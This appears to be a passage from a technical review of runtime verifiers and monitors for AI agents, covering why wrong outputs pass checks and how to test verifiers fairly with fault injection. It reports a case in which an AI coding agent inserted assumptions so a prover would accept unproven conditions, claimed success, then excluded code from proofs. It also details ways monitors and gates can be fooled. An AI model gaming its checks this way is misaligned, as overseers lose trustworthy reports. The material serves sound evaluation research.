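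On AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses planted instructions to try to divert an agent from its task, the monitor flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Using the same obligations on R-Judge, a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe, it flagged 71 of 301 unsafe records (23.6%) and 44 of 270 safe ones (16.3%).

Detection fell by about two thirds on errors that were outside the specification but that the researchers had foreseen, and they had expected a low figure. Most of the unsafe records in R-Judge do harm through the content of a text, such as a privacy leak or bad advice, which an obligation about types of action doesn't cover.

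The 70.1% is also less impressive than it looks because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so the monitor in effect flags every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would do as well. In the banking tasks, the monitor flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks but also 79.2% of the harmless runs, because banking agents routinely make payments. In the travel tasks, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%. Detection thus varied widely with the kind of task, even with one fixed set of obligations and one benchmark.

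In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) audit the simulated tools that agent benchmarks use. They turn each tool's documentation into checkable clauses, call the tool in a fresh environment and compare the environment before and after the call. For example, a telecom tool's documentation says that it adds data only to active lines. When their checker called the tool to add 40 gigabytes to a suspended line, it added the data and billed the customer.

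The checker was tested on tools with injected defects. It missed most of the defects, although none of the 25 flags it raised in that test was false. It did flag two of five negative controls, which are cases it should have left alone. In 29 of 33 scored misses, a clause in the specification covered the defect, but the checker never tried an input that revealed it.

A runtime verifier, by contrast, checks the calls that the agent actually makes. If a customer's line is suspended, the defect appears on that call. But the verifier must be able to observe the result, which was a common difficulty in the audit. For one benchmark's telecom, airline and retail tools, the checker couldn't grade 96 of 180 clauses.

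Bellibatlu and colleagues also have a scanner that checks a tool's code for five suspicious patterns without running it. They modelled several of the patterns on defects they had already found. In the tools from their earlier audits, the scanner flagged 14 of 15 confirmed defect sites. In twelve tools they had set aside for a blind audit, it flagged neither of the two defect sites they eventually confirmed.

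Two sites are too few for a reliable rate, but the defects are good examples of what a list of known patterns leaves out. According to one tool's documentation, a cancelled event no longer appears in the calendar, but the tools that list events still return it. Running the tool and checking it against the documentation exposed that error. The other tool is supposed to email new participants, but its code cannot send email. The checker crashed on that tool before giving a verdict, and the researchers confirmed the defect by reading the code.

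## Why do some wrong outputs satisfy every obligation?

SilentGuard withheld every wrong count that came from the faulty index but none that came from word-stem matching. An obligation checks something computed from the output, such as whether a heading is present or whether three counts add up. A wrong output passes whenever the computed result is acceptable. This can happen in several ways, which call for different remedies.

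### Errors the obligations don't describe

Suppose the tumour catalogue returns a record with a notes field, and the schema requires that field to contain text. "This sample passed quality control" and "This sample failed quality control" both satisfy the schema. None of the verifier's obligations depends on what the text means, so it accepts the note whether it is true or false.

Searching for particular words helps only a little. *Bounded Loops* catalogues 69 tasks in which an agent keeps revising a file until a separate program, called a gate, accepts it. The gates judge the agent's own files instead of tool outputs, but they work the same way as obligations. One gate required a non-disclosure agreement to contain certain clauses, but accepted a version that kept a clause's heading and negated the text beneath it. Another searched data-processing terms for required phrases and accepted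 a phrase that occurred inside a denial. A third accepted operating instructions that had all seven required headings and nothing under them.

Numerical checks can have the same gap. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes an air traffic control simulator in which an aircraft had to fly a holding pattern, a racetrack-shaped loop over a fixed point. The aircraft flew the right shape 8.5 nautical miles away and never crossed the point. A test suite dedicated to holding patterns passed throughout because it checked only the order of the turns and straight legs, not the aircraft's position.

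### Errors that preserve the tested relation

An obligation can also check an incorrect number and still pass, as the count identity does for word-stem errors. In the catalogue with 120 human samples, 30 are liver samples and 90 are not. If 8 of those 90 are labelled "liver organoid" and the service matches only the beginnings of labels, it returns 38 for "liver" and 82 for "not liver". These counts still add up to 120 because the 8 records wrongly included in the first are missing from the second.

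The check passes for any consistent misreading of a condition. Let U be the set of records that meet the request's other conditions, here the 120 human samples. The service should select the true liver samples, but selects the records in some other set M. It does this in every query, so "liver" means the records in M and "not liver" means the records outside it. Then

- N(human and liver) = |U ∩ M|
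- N(human and not liver) = |U \ M|
- N(human) = |U|

Every record in U is either in M or outside it, never both, so the first two counts always add up to the third. The proof uses no other fact about M. M could contain the kidney samples or any other subset of U, and the check would still pass. In this example, the reported count could be anything from 0 to 120.

An ignored filter fails the check only because it isn't a consistent misreading. If the service had consistently taken "liver" to mean every record, it would have returned 120 and 0, and the check would have passed.

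SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition in the request, but this doesn't close the gap. If the service also misreads "human", the same proof works with U as the set of records that the service takes to be human. More generally, the two conditions divide the 400 samples into four groups:

| | Liver | Not liver |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 30 | 90 |
| Not human | 20 | 260 |

If any four numbers replace these, and the service answers each query by adding up the relevant ones, the identity holds for both conditions. It therefore holds even if the service counts the same records twice in every query.

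Dip and colleagues tested this limit with a simulated service that inflates every filtered count and adjusts its other replies to match. The full check flagged only 2.8% of the service's answers, and randomly choosing which conditions to test didn't help.

The misreading can also be in the agent's request, as it was in most of the wrong answers that Dip and colleagues replayed from services with query strings. Some of those requests used a plain word instead of a named field. M is then roughly the set of records that mention the word, and the service has made no mistake.

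### Expected values from the same faulty source

Many obligations compare the output with an expected value. If the fault changes both by the same amount, the comparison succeeds.

In Canedo's simulator, the width of a holding pattern is twice the aircraft's turn radius, and the radius is proportional to the square of the speed. Changing the speed from 230 to 200 knots therefore multiplies the width by (200/230)², or about 0.76. The test allowed a deviation of only 6%, yet it accepted a pattern that was 24% too narrow because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turn-radius function, at the same wrong speed. The expected width therefore matched the simulated one.

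Canedo calls this kind of test state-anchored. A specification-anchored test takes its expected value from constants or published procedures outside the code it judges. Faulty code can affect a comparison through

- the expected value itself
- the width of the tolerance
- a quantity that goes into the expected value, such as the speed
- the code that sets up the test scenario.

Canedo found no case of a faulty tolerance width in the simulator's 12 property-test suites.

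Canedo measured the effect with mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate error each. The original suite caught 26% of 46 mutants of the holding-pattern code. After Canedo removed the test's dependence on that code, the suite caught 46%, with no additional assertions. Almost all of the gain came from taking the speed from published procedure instead of from the simulated aircraft, which exposed eight more mutants. Fixing the expected-value function exposed only one. Canedo also made a sound test elsewhere in the simulator depend on the code it checked, and that test then missed 4 of 19 mutants. Canedo predicted the direction of these effects, but the results come from a single system by a single author, so the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere.

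A verifier can accept a wrong converted price if it gets the exchange rate from the same service as the tool, because both calculations then use the same wrong rate.

### Checks with nothing to examine

One task in *Bounded Loops* is to repair accounts that don't balance. The gate checked that debits equaled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, because both totals are zero and no transaction lacks a category, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction. The instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate didn't check for deletions.

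*Bounded Loops* calls a gate vacuous if it accepts when the thing it should examine is absent or empty. Any rule of the form "every item must satisfy this condition" behaves this way. For example, "every record in the reply meets the filter" is true of an empty reply, and it stays true when half the matching records are missing. Dip and colleagues point out that such a check can remove a record that doesn't belong but can't reveal one the service never returned.

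Sometimes the gate itself is the reason there is nothing to check. In another task, the gate had to find invented legal citations. It built a search pattern from the abbreviations in a file of known law reports, then looked up every citation that matched. The researchers gave it an invented case, *Smith v. Jones*, 500 F.3d 100. The pattern had no entry for that series of reports, so the gate found no citations, and therefore no invalid ones, and accepted the document. The gate can miss the citations it is meant to catch, because an invented citation may well name a series that isn't in the file.

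The fix is to require that the items exist. The accounts gate now has a list of the original transactions and requires all of them to be present. This is harder for a search tool, because the expected number of results is usually unknown.

*Bounded Loops* reports 47 defects in gates that had already passed review and shipped:

| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| The gate accepted broken work | 20 |
| The gate still accepted broken work after a partial repair | 14 |
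| The gate reported that it couldn't run when it should have rejected the work | 11 |
| The gate rejected correct work | 2 |

The paper attributes all 47 to vacuity, which seems too broad. A vacuous gate wrongly accepts, so vacuity doesn't explain why a gate would reject correct work. It doesn't explain the negated contract clause either, because nothing is missing from that contract. The 34 wrong acceptances are the relevant figure for how wrong outputs pass. They come from one catalogue, whose gates the researchers built themselves, so they don't show how often other verifiers accept wrong outputs.

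Knowing about vacuous checks doesn't reliably prevent people from writing them. The researchers searched the 2,811 functions in their own test suite and found 14 vacuous tests. One researcher had written one of these that same day, after hours of fixing the same defect in the catalogue. Three were security tests, including one meant to check that no tool accepts a file path. That test still passed when the researchers removed all the tools.

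### Values chosen by the party being checked

A check can have plenty of data to examine and still rely on the tool's own report of what it did. For example, a verifier might require each reply to repeat the filters in the request. If the service copies the filters into its reply before running the search, the check tests only whether the copying worked, and the reply lists the quality filter even if the service never applied it.

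*Bounded Loops* calls such checks self-attested and describes three, which it doesn't count among the 47. In one, the software required every passing verdict to include a written explanation, and it tested whether the explanation was empty by calling the explanation object's own text-trimming function. A verdict passed with an object that contained no text, because the object's version of that function returned "looks-fine". Requiring the explanation to exist wouldn't have helped, because the object did exist. The fix was to apply Python's standard trimming function instead.

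In another case, a test for an installer used a stand-in for the Python interpreter that always reported a successful installation, but the real interpreter on many systems refuses to install packages that way. The researchers rewrote the test to cover where the installer puts its files, and the old installer failed five of the seven new cases.

An agent that writes the material for its own check can weaken that check. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI coding agents write security software and the conditions that an automatic prover would check. When one agent couldn't prove some of the conditions, it added statements that made the prover assume them, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed. After Philipp banned such assumptions in the agent's instructions, the agent instead excluded code from the proof in many places.

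### Requirements that are wrong

A verifier can also test an output thoroughly against the wrong requirement. In the iNaturalist experiment, for example, the documentation gave the wrong date format. A verifier with an obligation copied from that documentation would accept every faulty request and flag the correct ones. These false alarms could reveal the mistake, but they might never occur, because an agent that follows the same documentation never sends a correct request.

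Philipp gives an example from FrodoKEM, a cryptographic scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The agent's code always packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest of the scheme's sizes. The prover accepted every obligation, and tests against published inputs and outputs passed for the smallest size. Only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the error.

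Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. But the proofs for FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors such as overflow, not what the encoder should compute, so the defect is also an error that no obligation describes. A stronger proof might still have missed it. If the agent had written the two-bit rule into the specification as well, the prover would have confirmed that the code followed the rule.

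In the same project, an agent swapped two inputs when deriving the keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Again the prover accepted every obligation, because none of them covered the key derivation. The opening exchange seemed to work, since it doesn't depend on the order of those inputs. The error appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would presumably have communicated without revealing the error, because both would have swapped the inputs in the same way.

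### Executions that leave the same evidence

A verifier can't distinguish some errors from correct executions, however well its obligations are written, because both give it exactly the same evidence. A verifier that computes its verdict from that evidence alone must give both the same verdict. If it also uses random choices, it flags both with the same probability. Its detection rate on such errors therefore equals its false-alarm rate on the correct executions that look the same, so it can't raise one without raising the other.

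For example, a catalogue with 38 real liver samples among its 120 human samples would also return 38, 82 and 120, so no rule about these three numbers can distinguish it from the faulty catalogue.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that wrote *SilentProbe*, apply the argument in *ADF-EA* to a remote call whose outcome is unknown. Their system checks the actions of agents that control physical devices, but a payment is a simpler example. An agent asks a service to pay an invoice and receives no confirmation. Either the payment went through and the confirmation was lost, or the request never arrived.

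Assume that everything the agent can read looks the same in both cases, however long it waits. The service doesn't recognise repeated requests and can't reverse a payment, and nobody else will pay the invoice. Then no agent can guarantee that it

- never reports a payment that didn't happen
- never pays twice
- eventually completes the payment in both cases.

If the payment request got lost, the agent must send it again at some point, say after checking three times, or the payment never happens. Until then, the agent has observed exactly what it would have observed if the payment had gone through, so it would resend the request in that case too and pay twice. Random choices don't help, because an agent that is certain to try again in one case is certain to try again in the other.

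Li and colleagues don't claim this as a new principle, since designers of distributed systems have long known the problem. It does show what kinds of information or guarantee would help:

- **A record of this particular call.** If the service lists completed payments under the identifier of the request, the agent can look it up. A lower account balance is weaker evidence, because another payment might have caused it. Similarly, an open door doesn't show that the agent's command opened it.
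- **Proof that the call can no longer take effect.** A missing record isn't enough if the original request might still arrive late. The agent also needs a deadline after which the service would refuse it.
- **Protection against duplicates.** If the service supports idempotency keys, the agent can safely send the request again without knowing what happened the first time. A reliable way to reverse the extra payment could also solve the problem.

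Without any of these, the verifier should leave the outcome unresolved. Li and colleagues tried this in three simulated household tasks, where an agent had to put an object in a container and close it. The agent placed the object successfully, but the researchers withheld the evidence. Their system blocked all four attempts to repeat the action, and the agents eventually stopped with the containers still open. In a separate scripted run, the evidence appeared on the second look, and the task finished without a repeat. These are only a few development runs, but they show that leaving an outcome unresolved can keep an agent from finishing a task even when its action succeeded.

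### Choosing a remedy

If the verifier has data that differs between the correct and the wrong output, or can get it from the same source, a better obligation can use the difference to reject the wrong output. Otherwise, the verifier needs evidence from another source or, for an action, a guarantee that repeating the action is safe. If the requirement itself is wrong, someone has to correct it first.

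| Remedy | Error that passed | What would expose or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Better obligation | Empty ledger | Require the original transactions |
| Better obligation | Aircraft circling beside its fixed point | Test its distance from the point |
| Better obligation | Holding pattern too narrow | Use the published speed |
| Better obligation | Negated contract clause | Test the wording under the heading |
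| New evidence | Converted price based on a wrong exchange rate | Get the rate from another source |
| New evidence or a guarantee | Payment with no confirmation | Look up the request's identifier, or use a service that ignores repeats |
| Corrected requirement | Wrong date format in the documentation | Compare it with how the service behaves |
| Corrected requirement | Two bits per coefficient for every size | Compare it with the published standard |

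People can give up too soon on finding an obligation that would catch an error. *Bounded Loops* first classified four errors as impossible to check mechanically, then found a way to check each of them. In one, an agent had labelled a documentation change as a change to the build process. The initial assumption was that a program would need to understand the change, but the labelling rules already reserve a separate label for documentation.

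The same wrong count can also need different remedies depending on its cause. If the service matches the beginnings of labels, a verifier that knows all the tissue labels can catch the error by counting each one separately. The counts are 38 for "liver", 8 for "liver organoid" and 82 for everything else, which add up to 128 instead of 120. But if somebody entered those 8 samples in the database as plain "liver", the counts are 38, 0 and 82, and the total is correct. The verifier would need information from outside the database, such as the laboratory's original records.

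## How can fault injection test a verifier fairly?

Some of the weak checks described above were found only because someone deliberately gave them bad input, such as the invented citation *Smith v. Jones*. Fault injection does this systematically. A tester introduces known faults and counts how many of the resulting wrong outputs the verifier flags. This is often the only practical way to measure a detection rate, because nobody knows which outputs are wrong in ordinary traffic. But the tester's choice of faults can determine that rate.

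### Faults that match the rules

Suppose the person who wrote the catalogue's count check also writes fifty faults to test it. They are thinking of ignored filters, so in all fifty faults the service ignores a filter, and the check flags every one. This is injector–detector alignment, where the faults and the rules come from the same idea of what can go wrong, so detection is high by construction. It can happen without any dishonesty, because people who have spent months on one kind of error tend to think of that kind first.

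In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) of the chip maker Infineon test agents that extract values from the datasheets of electronic components. One model gave correct values without ever opening a datasheet. A setting meant to force well-formed answers had stopped it from calling any tools, and it made up the source text it claimed to quote. Comparing the values with the datasheet didn't reveal this, because they were correct.

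Ye and Lin then wrote a detector with two rules, which look only at the tools the agent called. One rule flags a run in which the agent never navigated the datasheet. The other flags a run in which it navigated but never used the text search or the table extraction, the tools for taking a second look. (The detector therefore checks the agent's behaviour, not the tool outputs, but the testing problem is the same.)

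To test the detector, Ye and Lin took 25 claims from datasheets and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on each, once without the navigation tools and once without the second-look tools. They set each answer to a value known to be correct. The detector flagged all 50 runs, which was guaranteed because the agent couldn't call the tools they had removed. Ye and Lin call this result "recall by construction" and say they haven't measured detection of runs that use the tools and still go wrong.

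In another 100 runs, Claude and GPT-5.1 had all their tools, but every call returned either nothing or text from another component's datasheet. The models gave only 8 answers, all wrong. Six accurately reported what the wrong datasheet said. In one of these, Claude reported a row about a motor driver as the operating temperature of a light sensor. The two rules can't catch this kind of error, because the agent did call its tools.

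The detector also raised no flags on 207 clean runs, but this is limited evidence that it avoids false alarms. All of those runs used a second-look tool, five times on average, so the second rule could fire only if something went drastically wrong.

### A test design

A fairer test has the following steps:

1. Freeze the verifier and record a hash of its code, rules and prompts, so that others can confirm which version the test used.
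2. Get the faults from someone who hasn't seen the obligations, or from records of real incidents.
3. Put each fault where it would arise in practice, which often means in the service and not in a single reply.
4. Pair each faulty run with a clean control that is the same except for the fault.
5. Confirm that the fault took effect, by comparing the delivered output with the right answer.
6. Establish whether the verifier could have obtained evidence against the wrong output.
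7. Log everything that the agent and the verifier received, in order.
8. Run the verifier once and report the results separately for each error class, including "unknown" verdicts and false alarms on the controls.

The frozen version should also be the one deployed. Ye and Lin's live service omits the second of the two rules they tested and adds two they didn't test, so their results don't apply to it.

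Developers can of course repair the verifier afterwards, but the same faults can't then measure how good the repaired version is.

### Ten faults from an outside reader

In *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, Xu and Tao (2026) show how much the first two steps can change a result. They studied software behind a chat interface that handles several agent sessions at once. The software rebuilds each conversation from events that may arrive twice, late or out of order. Their test suite replays prepared sequences of events and checks the resulting conversation.

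The suite originally had eleven checks. A correct version of the software passed all of them, and a version with six deliberate defects failed eight. But when Xu and Tao removed only the code that discards repeated events, all eleven checks still passed. One reason was that every repeated event in the tests also had an old sequence number, so a different part of the software rejected it.

They added a twelfth check, froze the suite and recorded its hash. A reader of their manuscript, who had seen a description of the system and the titles of the checks but not the test inputs, then specified ten faults. The suite caught five of them.

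To find out what happened to the other five, Xu and Tao replayed every test on the correct and the faulty software and compared the two versions after each step.

| Fault that survived | Why no check failed |
|---|---|
| Treats session names that differ only in capital letters as the same | No test used two such names |
| Lets an update with an equal version number undo a finished state | The test used only a lower version number |
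| Lets an acknowledgment overwrite a more detailed status | The acknowledgment never arrived after the event it acknowledged |
| Discards repeated messages but not repeated status events | No test repeated a status event |
| Remembers only one event when it looks for repeats | No test repeated an event after a different one |

The first three faults did not change the software's behavior on any test input, so even a perfect check would have passed it. The last two made its internal record of past events wrong, but the error never became visible. A check that inspected that record could have caught both without new inputs.

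When a faulty service happens to return the right answer to a request, a runtime verifier has no wrong output to detect. This happened often in Dip and colleagues' test with faults written after the freeze. Counting such cases as misses would understate the verifier's performance, and counting flags on them as detections would overstate it.

Xu and Tao listed seven ways in which test inputs could differ and found that their tests covered only two. Before writing new tests, they predicted which of the five gaps had let each fault through. They then added one test per gap and reused the old pass conditions. All five surviving faults failed the tests that Xu and Tao had predicted, which brought the score to ten out of ten. They don't present this as a second measurement, because they had derived the new tests from those faults. A fair score for the enlarged suite would need new faults from someone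 who hadn't seen these.

The score of five out of ten doesn't estimate everyday detection either, because the reader was trying to get past the checks. Even if the ten faults had been a random sample, the score would be consistent with any true detection rate from about 19% to 81%.

The outside faults also revealed a possible sign of alignment between faults and checks. When every injected fault triggers the check with the matching name, the faults were probably written from the list of checks. Xu and Tao had written five faults, one for each category of check, and each triggered checks only in its own category. The reader's faults matched the categories less neatly. For example, a fault in how the software recognises repeated events triggered only a check on whether different update channels agree.

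Each source of faults has its own bias. Someone who knows the titles of the checks can write faults meant to fall outside them, as this reader did. A blind author, like the one who wrote Panthi and Abdelfattah's incident-based faults, can't do this but may by chance write faults that are easy to detect. Incident records describe real faults, but only those that somebody eventually noticed. Using two of these sources is better than trying to pick the best one.

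### Clean controls

A verifier that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, so a test also needs correct outputs. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) made the correct outputs as similar to the faulty ones as they could. Their verifier, Sauron, uses a language model to judge the finished work of a personal-assistant agent. It searches the record of the agent's actions and the final state of the user's data, and bases its verdict only on claims it has checked against their source.

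The test has 637 pairs, 49 for each of 13 fault families. Each pair consists of a faulty version and a control from the same episode. In one family, the researchers delete a value that a tool reported as saved, and the control keeps the value. They ran Sauron and four existing verifiers with the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows some of the results.

| Verifier | Faults detected | False alarms on controls | Difference |
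|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 95 points |
| Autorubric, with the record of actions | 84% | 13% | 71 points |
| Gandalf, with the record of actions | 74% | 7% | 67 points |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | 36 points |
| Autorubric, standard version | 51% | 68% | −17 points |

Agent-as-a-Judge has a higher detection rate than Gandalf, but it also flags 42% of the clean control cases, so many of its detections may be largely unrelated to the fault.

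A control is useful only if the two episodes in the pair differ in the way the tester intended. If the researchers delete a successful tool call that the agent had made twice, the remaining call still meets the requirement, so the episode labeled faulty isn't faulty. Sanayei and colleagues therefore excluded calls with a duplicate, as well as calls that reported success but returned a result with signs of failure. These exclusions make the labels more reliable, but they also remove messy episodes, which may be harder to judge.

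Another family of test pairs checks whether the verifier blames the agent whenever anything looks abnormal. A service returns an error, and the verifier has to decide whether the agent attempted the action. The right verdict is yes in both halves of the pair, so a verifier that blames the agent for the error loses points.

Sauron's 97% still reflects a form of alignment between faults and criteria, because in every pair the verifier judged a single criterion that the researchers had aimed at the injected fault. When they deleted a tool call, the criterion was that this call had occurred. The specification therefore covered every fault, and the test measured how reliably Sauron checks a criterion, not whether criteria written in advance would have covered the fault.

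Sanayei and colleagues also tested Sauron on TRAIL, a collection of 148 recorded runs in which other researchers had marked 841 real errors. Here the criteria were broad, each stating that the run contained no error of a certain category. Sauron found 73% of the marked locations in the larger part of the collection and 43% in the smaller part, and got both the location and the category right for 44% and 10%, respectively. It did better than the other verifiers. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 97% because Sauron had no final state to inspect, but they are probably closer to what a user would see when nobody knows in advance what has gone wrong.

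The averages also hide differences between the families. The gap between Sauron's detection rate and its false alarm rate was at least 90 points in twelve families, but only 69 points in the family where the researchers moved a tool call to after the agent's final reply.

These scores also depend on how "unknown" verdicts are counted. Sanayei and colleagues count an abstention as an error in both halves of a pair, so a verifier that always abstains scores −100 points. Autorubric scored −94 on one family even with the record of actions. In that family the fault was in the final state, which Autorubric couldn't see, so it may have abstained. Counting abstentions separately would show whether it did.

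### Confirming that the fault took effect

Injectors can fail often enough to ruin an experiment. Panthi and Abdelfattah discarded one because so many of their faults had missed the intended tool. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, avoided this with an automatic audit. They injected ten kinds of fault into five multi-agent applications, with five inputs for each kind. A program compared each faulty run with a clean run on the same input to check for the expected effect. For instance, a fault that sends a call to the wrong tool counts only if that tool behaves differently from the right one. When the effect was missing, the researchers repaired the injector and kept the case.

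The audit also showed that one fault was much less uniform than its description. Zhang and colleagues delayed messages between agents by about 15 seconds, but the work that followed took a variable amount of time. The delayed runs measured from 3 seconds faster than the clean run to 26 seconds slower.

However, an audit can reintroduce alignment between the injected faults and the verifier's rules. Zhang and colleagues confirm a loop fault by finding at least three identical calls, so a verifier that flags three identical calls would detect every loop in the collection. Confirming faults by comparing the delivered output with the right answer avoids this problem, because the comparison doesn't depend on any symptom. The tester also has to remove traces of the injection. Zhang and colleagues deleted markers and labels from their data that a detector could have used to identify the fault.

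It also matters where the fault is injected. Mazumder and Lia's workbench runs the agent once on real tools and stores every reply, then runs it again on the stored replies with exactly one changed. This is a good way to test an agent because nothing else in the environment has changed when the two runs diverge.

For a verifier that sends follow-up queries, changing a single reply can make the test too easy. Take the word-stem fault in the catalogue with 120 human samples, which turns the liver count of 30 into 38:

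| Where the tester puts the fault | Human and liver | Human and not liver | Sum | Human | Count check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the service | 38 | 82 | 120 | 120 | Passes |
| In the first reply only | 38 | 90 | 128 | 120 | Fails |

The agent receives the same wrong count of 38 in both cases. A real service with this fault would make the same error in every query, so the first row is more realistic. The second row would be more realistic for a fault that affects only one reply, such as a timeout during the first query.

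### Was there any evidence to find?

A verifier can miss a fault because its rules are poor or because nothing it received contradicted the output. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for agents. In one test, an agent asks an airline's system to change a reservation, and the injected fault blocks the change but still reports success. In one run, the agent tells the user that the flight has changed before it reads the reservation, which is unchanged, so the false statement doesn't show that it ignored evidence. In another run, the agent does ignore evidence, because it reads the unchanged reservation first and still tells the user that the flight has changed.

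He and colleagues turn this into a condition for interpreting results. Let T_E be the step at which evidence against the fault has become visible, and T_S the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact. A claim that the agent relied on a fault despite timely evidence requires

T_E < T_S.

Not everything related to the fault counts as evidence. It must

- come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty reply
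- concern the same person, order or other item
- concern the same state or request
- be independent of the injected change
- be enough to contradict the faulty reply, given what the agent can know.

For example, an agent can't tell from a list of a product's available options that an order has the wrong one until the agent knows which version of the product the order contains.

The researchers included a case only after finding at least one permitted sequence of actions that would reveal the evidence in time. They built 120 cases from four kinds of fault and tested five models in 1,191 faulted runs. The fault took effect in 1,189 of them.

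That the evidence is obtainable doesn't mean that the agent obtains it. On the reservation fault, GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before relying on the change in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-v4-pro never saw it in 30 runs. Across the five models, the agent treated the failed change as successful in 101 of 141 runs:

| When the evidence became visible | Runs in which the agent relied on the fault |
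|---|---|
| Before the first use | 17 |
| After the first use | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

Only 17 of the 101 runs involve an agent that had the evidence in time, so the 101 alone don't show that agents disregard evidence 72% of the time. The timing also varied between repeated runs. In 11 of 89 groups with the same case and model, the evidence changed category between runs, for example by arriving before first use in some and later or never in others. The tester therefore has to log what each run delivered, because a case that is fair in one run may not be fair in another.

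Because reading the logs takes judgment, three reviewers independently labelled 120 runs, and a fourth settled their disagreements. The automatic labels for whether the agent relied on the fault matched the final labels in 111 of the 120 runs.

The same question applies to verifiers, although He and colleagues didn't test any at runtime. A verifier that only watches the agent's traffic can catch the blocked reservation change if the agent happens to read the reservation again. One that reads the reservation itself doesn't depend on the agent. A tester can therefore sort the misses by cause:

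- The verifier had the evidence but accepted the output, so an obligation is missing or too weak.
- The evidence was available, but the verifier never requested it.
- No evidence was available, so no rule could have helped.

Unavoidable misses should still count in the overall rate, because users will encounter those faults too. If a verifier flags 60 of 100 wrong outputs and 20 of the others left no evidence, its detection rate is 60%. Testers can also fairly report that it caught 60 of the 80 it could have caught, as long as they give both figures.

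### Disabling a check to test the tests

Mutation testing puts faults into the verifier instead of the tools. The tester disables or corrupts one check, runs the whole test set again and sees whether any result changes. If nothing changes, then probably no test exercises the check, another check catches the same faults, or the check never worked. Wu's personal assistant had 67 empty checks that never worked. Mutation testing would have revealed the problem months earlier, because disabling any of them would have changed no results.

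In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a program that controls which tool calls may go ahead and what happens when one fails. They disabled five of its protections, one at a time, and ran their 43 tests on each version.

| Protection disabled | Tests that failed |
|---|---|
| Use only suppliers that meet the requirements | 15 |
| Refuse calls that lack authority | 4 |
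| Don't switch suppliers when the outcome of a call is unknown | 3 |
| Remove undeclared fields from the request | 2 |
| Remember completed calls | 2 |

The tests detected every change, but two of the protections depend on only two tests each, which the total of 43 would not have shown.

The crudest mutation disables a whole check, but a partly broken check is often harder to notice. For example, Dip and colleagues' first count check tested only the last condition in a request. A tester can restore that defect in the current version. If every test request has only one condition, or the injected service always ignores the last condition, all the tests will still pass.

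Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied a wider range of changes to ten systems of cooperating agents. They made 1,084 mutants by changing which agents can hand over work, which tools they may use and what instructions they have. Because a language model can behave differently between runs, they ran each test three times each on the original and the mutant and used the majority result.

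Ordinary tests were worst at catching the deletion of a rule forbidding an agent to use a particular tool. Three ordinary test suites caught only 19% to 28% of these deletions. Such tests mostly check whether a task gets done, and deleting a prohibition rarely prevents that. A reference suite with a test for every agent, permission, prohibition and handover caught every such deletion. But Kahani and Bagherzadeh generated the mutants from the same list of elements, so the perfect score is another case of alignment, and they treat it only as an upper bound.

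A high mutation score means that the tests would fail if an existing check broke. The score doesn't measure how the verifier handles errors it has no check for, so it can't replace testing with faults from outside the verifier.

### What a perfect score shows

Suppose a verifier misses none of n injected faults. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

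p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50 this gives 5.8%. A verifier that misses 5% of faults would still have about an 8% chance of catching all 50.

| Faults tested, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The bound applies only to the mix of faults in the test. If all 50 faults are ignored filters, the result places no limit on how often the verifier misses word-stem errors. If the verifier catches every ignored filter but no word-stem errors, and word-stem errors make up 30% of faults in practice, it misses 30% of faults despite a perfect test score and a bound of 5.8%. For the datasheet detector, the bound is irrelevant because the result of the 50 trials was certain in advance.

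The trials must also be independent, and repeated instances of the same fault usually aren't. Waghmare and Sufi tested 12 fault scenarios with 50 different inputs each. In three of the scenarios, the supplier carried out an action but the program didn't receive an acceptable reply. A policy of always trying the next supplier then duplicated the action for every input. Waghmare and Sufi point out that 50 variants of the input don't test 50 different failure mechanisms, and in these scenarios the 49 inputs after the first added almost nothing.

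Ye and Lin found no false alarms in 207 clean runs, and they show how much the upper bound on the false-alarm rate depends on which runs are counted as independent. Treating all the runs as independent gives a bound of 1.4%. But the runs include repeats of the same claim with the same model. Counting each combination of claim and model once leaves 74 trials and a bound of 4.0%. Counting each claim once leaves 25 trials and a bound of about 11%.

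The same correction applies to faults. Suppose a test has five error classes with ten instances each, and the verifier catches all 50. If it always catches either every instance of a class or none, the test contains five independent results, and the bound is 45%, not 5.8%. Often the truth lies in between. If two instances of the same class have a correlation of ρ, then n faults with m instances per class are worth roughly

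n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With ρ = 0.5, the 50 faults are worth about nine, which gives a bound of about 28%. Even this assumes that the five classes are a random sample of those that occur in practice, and nobody has a complete list to sample from.

With a fixed budget, adding error classes is usually better than repeating the ones already in the test. Repeats are worthwhile when detection varies within a class, as it did when SilentGuard was tested with a service that counted some records twice. A few instances of each class will show whether more are needed.

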